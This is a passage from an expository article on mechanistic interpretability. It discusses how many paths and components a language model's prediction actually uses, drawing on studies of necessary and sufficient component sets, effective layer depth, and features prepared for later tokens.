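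The number of paths grows much faster than the number of edges. Six layers of three nodes have 51 edges, fewer than the 68 in ACDC's Greater-Than circuit, but 729 paths. Eleven layers of ten nodes have 1,020 edges, slightly fewer than the smaller CodeLlama circuit, but 100 billion paths. Real circuits aren't connected this regularly, so these figures only show how many paths circuits of these sizes could have.

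Even if every edge is necessary, some paths may carry no influence. Suppose nodes A and B both feed node M, which feeds C and D. M writes two numbers to the residual stream, one that depends only on A and one that depends only on B. C reads the first number and D reads the second. All four edges matter, and together they form four paths, but only A → M → C and B → M → D carry influence. An edge test can't distinguish this model from one in which all four paths do.

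Path patching can test the path A → M → D separately. If we give D the value M would have had with A's counterfactual output, while C still receives M's original value, the model's output doesn't change. The path is therefore possible but not realised for that pair of prompts.

Isolating Path Effects, one of the competition entries, scores complete paths from the input to the output instead of edges. It removes the effect of a single path by changing only what the nodes along it pass to each other. Arad and colleagues report that its CMD on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 was 0.02, level with the best edge methods. On the same task in Qwen, its CMD was 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best edge methods.

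Miller and colleagues did not test paths in their experiments because a full model has too many, but testing them is more practical after finding a circuit. At a thousand tests per second, testing all 81 paths would take less than a tenth of a second, but testing 100 billion would still take about three years.

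## How much of a model one prediction uses

A circuit search can find a small set of components that reproduces a prediction, but the other components may duplicate what the set does, cancel each other out or prepare information for later tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, a typical prediction uses anywhere from 2 to about 210,000 components, depending on what one counts.

### Five meanings of "use"

Suppose ten components can affect whether a model answers "yes". On one prompt, one of them outputs zero, and two write vectors that don't affect the score for "yes". The other seven all do the same job, and each adds 1 to the score. The model answers "yes" if the score is at least 4, so any four of these seven are enough.

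| Set | Members in the example |
|---|---|
| Possible: the architecture lets the component affect the answer | All ten |
| Active: the component's output is not zero on this prompt | Nine |
| Contributing: the component's output changes the score | Seven |
| Necessary: removing the component changes the answer | None |
| Sufficient: these components give the answer without the others | Any four voters |

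Removing one of the seven voters leaves a score of 6, which is still above the threshold of 4, so no single voter is necessary. Changing the answer requires removing four. Any four voters are also enough to produce the answer, so there are 35 sufficient sets of four. If the threshold were 7, every voter would be necessary and only the full group would be sufficient. If it were 1, any single voter would be sufficient, and changing the answer would require removing all seven.

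The same distinctions apply to paths. Changing the path through one voter changes the score but not the answer, so the path counts as realised if the metric is the score but not if it is the answer.

### Counting contributions with and without their signs

In the preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measures several of these sets on the same model. Oskin trained the main model, which has the GPT-2 small architecture without bias terms. It has 46,080 components, each of which is one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head's output.

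Oskin ranks the components by their direct effects on the logit of the predicted token and counts how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. Because the effects can be positive or negative, the total can be the net sum, the sum of the positive effects or the sum of the absolute values.

When contributions cancel, the number of components needed to reach 90% of the total depends heavily on which total is used. Suppose 10 components add 1 each, 1,000 add 0.1 each and 1,000 subtract 0.1 each. Taking the largest contributions first, it takes 9 components to reach 90% of the net sum (10), 900 to reach 90% of the positive total (110) and 1,800 to reach 90% of the total of absolute values (210).

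Across 115 predictions, each with a probability of at least 30%, the main model's median count was 53 using the net sum, 11,974 using the positive amounts and 23,971 using the absolute values.

The components outside the 53 also contribute a lot. Negative contributions typically totalled 20 times the net sum, so the positive ones must have totalled about 21 times. The 53 components add up to 90% of the net sum, which is only about 4% of the positive total. Many other groups of positive components could add up to the same amount, but they would need more members.

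### Upkeep or suppression

Oskin prefers the net sum, arguing that the cancelling contributions mostly move information between layers and keep the many concepts in the residual stream organised. If so, counting them as part of the explanation for one token would be a mistake.

Much of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of what it receives. For each layer, Oskin fitted one matrix to many positions and tested it on others. The matrix accounted for a median of 74% of the length of the layer's update, or 55% of its squared length, which is closer to the usual measure of explained variance. Replacing a single layer's update with the matrix's output left the model's top token unchanged on a median of 92% of predictions.

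But a fixed linear map can also help produce the answer. When such maps replaced all the layers at the position being read, the model still predicted its original token about a quarter of the time. Oskin acknowledges that upkeep and content don't occupy separate parts of the residual stream.

Oskin also looked for components that suppress a rival token, using 100 pairs of positions in each of six models. The two positions in a pair followed the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions, so each position's winning token was a plausible rival at the other. The net contribution to the rival was still positive in at least 95% of pairs. Removing the eight components that reduced the rival's score most made it win in 8% to 26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same removal would do as much for any other token. Removing eight of the components that contributed most to the winning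 token changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs.

These results are evidence that predictions on ordinary text rarely involve a few strong suppressors. They don't rule out such suppressors in particular tasks, such as the Mary-and-John task with its Negative Name Mover Heads. Many weak negative contributions could also affect the answer together. In Oskin's pairs, the rival had 63% to 84% of the winner's net sum. If the winner's net sum is 10 and the rival's is 8, the negative contributions to the winner total about 200 at the main model's typical ratio. Increasing them by 1% would lower the winner's net sum to the rival's.

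The net sum is therefore a reasonable way to find a short list of contributions that strongly support the chosen token, but it can't show that the contributions that cancel out are irrelevant to the choice.

### What the prediction needs and what is enough

To find a necessary set, Oskin removed the highest-ranked components one by one, at the position where the model makes its prediction, until the top token changed. This took a median of 13 components. Removing the same number at random changed the prediction at most 5% of the time. The removed components are necessary as a group, but many of them may be dispensable individually.

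The median also leaves out predictions that never changed. In a check on 39 predictions, 14 did not change after any removal from the ranked set. About a quarter of the other 25 returned to the original token at some point as Oskin removed more components. Self-repair also reduced the damage, so the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions.

The search for a sufficient set works in the opposite direction:

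1. Keep the necessary set, set every other component at that position to zero, and let the kept components recompute their outputs.
2. If the model no longer predicts the same token, find the kept component that has lost most of its contribution. Add the components that normally supply its input, and repeat until the token returns.
3. Remove every component that the set can do without.

The main model used a median of 8 components per prediction. In 115 cases, eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so 7% of the time. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that the model still made when every component at the position was set to zero.

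Oskin applied the same measurements to twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The median sufficient set had 2 to 16 components. The table gives the medians for the main model and five of the others:

| Model | 90% of net sum | 90% of absolute sum | Necessary | Sufficient | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 | 115 of 150 |
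| GPT-2 small | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT-125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 101 | 63,285 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

The smallest sets are the hardest to interpret. For Qwen2.5-7B, the search failed on almost half the predictions, which may be the ones that need more components. The search is also given the token it must reproduce and stops as soon as that token ranks first, so the reduced model can assign it a very different probability than the full model does. When Oskin kept a set at a position in another context, the reduced model produced the original token 7% of the time, so most sets do more than produce one fixed token.

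A prediction can also have several sufficient sets. When Oskin started the search from random components, it succeeded almost as often, but about a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the originals. Using the linear maps' predictions as replacement values instead of zeros hardly changed the set size (18 components against 16, though with a different search). But Oskin reports elsewhere that sufficiency results vary severalfold between zero, mean and resampled values, while necessity results vary little.

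None of these figures is a count of paths. Eight components in eight different layers could form up to 2^8 = 256 paths at one position. The sufficiency test also leaves the rest of the prompt intact, so the kept attention channels can bring in the results of any number of paths at earlier positions.

The ranking also misses components that act only through other components, as the S-Inhibition Heads mostly do. To find them, Oskin traced the inputs of the 90% set, then the inputs of those inputs, until no new components appeared. This reached about 1% to 3% of all components in the twelve models (11,114 in Mistral-7B). Removing these components changed at least 97% of predictions, compared with at most 7% for random sets of the same size.

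### How far later layers build on earlier ones

How long realised paths are depends on whether later layers use what earlier layers compute. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much each later layer's output changed:

effect of layer s on layer l = ‖output of l − output of l without s‖ / ‖output of l‖

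In the running example at x = 1, skipping f0 reduces f1's output from 0.3 to 0, so the effect is 1. If f1's output did not depend on f0, the effect would be 0 and the path through both would not be realised.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it, although layers in the second half were about as important for the current prediction as the early ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the layers in the second half mostly make separate adjustments to the prediction.

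If the last 40 layers did not depend on each other at all, a path through more than one of them would carry no influence. The architecture allows 2^40 paths through those layers, about a trillion, but only 41 could carry influence, namely the 40 that pass through a single layer and the one that skips them all. This is a limiting case, because the measured dependence was weak but not zero. It still suggests that paths through many late layers contribute little, much as Veit and colleagues found for long gradient paths in image networks.

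Measuring whole layers can also miss an important connection between two heads, because one head's output may be a small part of its layer's total. In a separate test, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from a later layer's input without letting the change spread. They found strong links between particular pairs of layers, some of them far apart.

Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that harder problems use longer paths. The average depth of the influential layers did not rise with the number of reasoning steps in a question or the difficulty level of a mathematics problem, with 20 examples per level. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

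In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from building up a prediction to refining it. Effective depth stayed at roughly the same share of all layers across model sizes and across tasks from everyday text to competition mathematics. Training models to write long chains of reasoning didn't increase it. Such models can instead write down an intermediate result and process it from the first layer in later passes, which extends the computation without lengthening the paths in any single pass.

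These shares depend heavily on how the switch is defined. For the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on everyday text, Hu and colleagues found the switch 69% of the way through the layers when they defined it as the point where layers stop erasing the stream's contents and begin to strengthen them. They found it at 97% when they defined it as the point where the top five predicted tokens begin to overlap with the final top five. They describe their measures as somewhat unstable.

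Results on a more controlled task were partly different. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short stories about families, in which a model has to combine 2 to 10 relationships to name another. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to do the whole computation in one pass. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers appeared several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did poorly on the task.

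They also changed one relationship in a story and used activation patching to follow that information to the final position. For longer chains of relationships, models generally used more layers to combine information from different tokens. The pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models they had fine-tuned on the task. The depth a model uses can therefore vary with difficulty, at least when difficulty means the number of relationships to combine. But an answer that appears in a later layer doesn't prove that a longer chain of components produced it, because a short chain might have run in later layers.

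*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes three ways models could use depth. In one, layers build increasingly abstract representations, and in another, they make small refinements along a smooth course. The paper concludes that most layers are similar. A few layers could still form an essential multi-step path, such as the one from a previous-token head to an induction head.

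### Routes that serve later tokens

A component that does nothing for the next token may still help with later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask why models learn features that the next prediction doesn't need. For the residual stream at a given layer and position, they sort the paths that carry the training gradient into three types:

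| Type | Route |
|---|---|
| Direct | Through this state to the prediction of the next token |
| Pre-cached | Through this state, then through attention to predictions at later positions |
| Shared | Around this state, but through weights that also help compute it |

Shared paths exist because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at one position, training can cause the model to compute it everywhere.

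One test used a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model also represents squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next. For these squares, the direct paths had no clear influence on learning (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74). The pre-cached paths (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared paths (2.93 to 9.91) had a positive influence. A feature can therefore be present at a position without any later token reading it there.

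Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-cached paths matter for language by training small models on children's stories while stopping the gradient from passing between positions. Later positions could still use information from earlier ones, but training no longer adjusted the earlier computations to help later predictions. The loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training, so the typical probability the model gave the correct token was less than half as high. Both kinds of model learned simple syntax about equally well.

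They also removed one learned feature at one position in a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the total effect on later ones. Features that mainly affected either the next prediction or later ones were more often related to code or formal structure than features in between. The features with the largest relative effect on later predictions were less useful than others for predicting which tokens would appear up to five places ahead, so the information a model stores for later is often not a forecast of the later words.

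Oskin doubts that preparation for later tokens explains most of the components outside a prediction's circuit. In the main model, keeping only the circuit at one position damaged the current prediction far less than keeping a random set of components of the same size. For the next 512 tokens, the two did almost equal damage, with a ratio of 0.98 to 0.99.

This result is weaker than it looks, because both versions remove nearly every component at the position. If the removed components were important for later tokens, both versions would do similar damage to those tokens. The comparison therefore shows that the circuit for the current token has no special value for later ones, but not that the other components don't matter to them.

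Csordás and colleagues' layer tests are more informative about where the routes to later tokens begin. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions, later tokens were affected if the layer was in the first half of the model. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. This is plausible because a layer's output can reach later positions only through the layers above it.

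### One prediction and many

A model can use only a small set of components for each prediction and still use most of them over a whole dataset. If each prediction used 53 components that no other prediction used, 870 predictions would be enough to use all 46,080 in Oskin's main model.

The sets of components that real predictions use overlap, but together they still cover most of the model. Over 1.5 million predictions, 43% of the components were among the top five contributors at least once, and 86% were at least once in the set that reached 90% of the net sum. Components are used very unevenly. With 53 components per prediction, equal use would give each component about 1,700 appearances, but 43% appeared fewer than 20 times.

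A circuit found for a whole task can miss components that are rarely used. If a component raises the logit difference by 2 on one prompt in 100 and has no effect on the others, its average effect is 0.02, and a search over the whole dataset would probably leave it out. Removing it could still change the answer to that one prompt.
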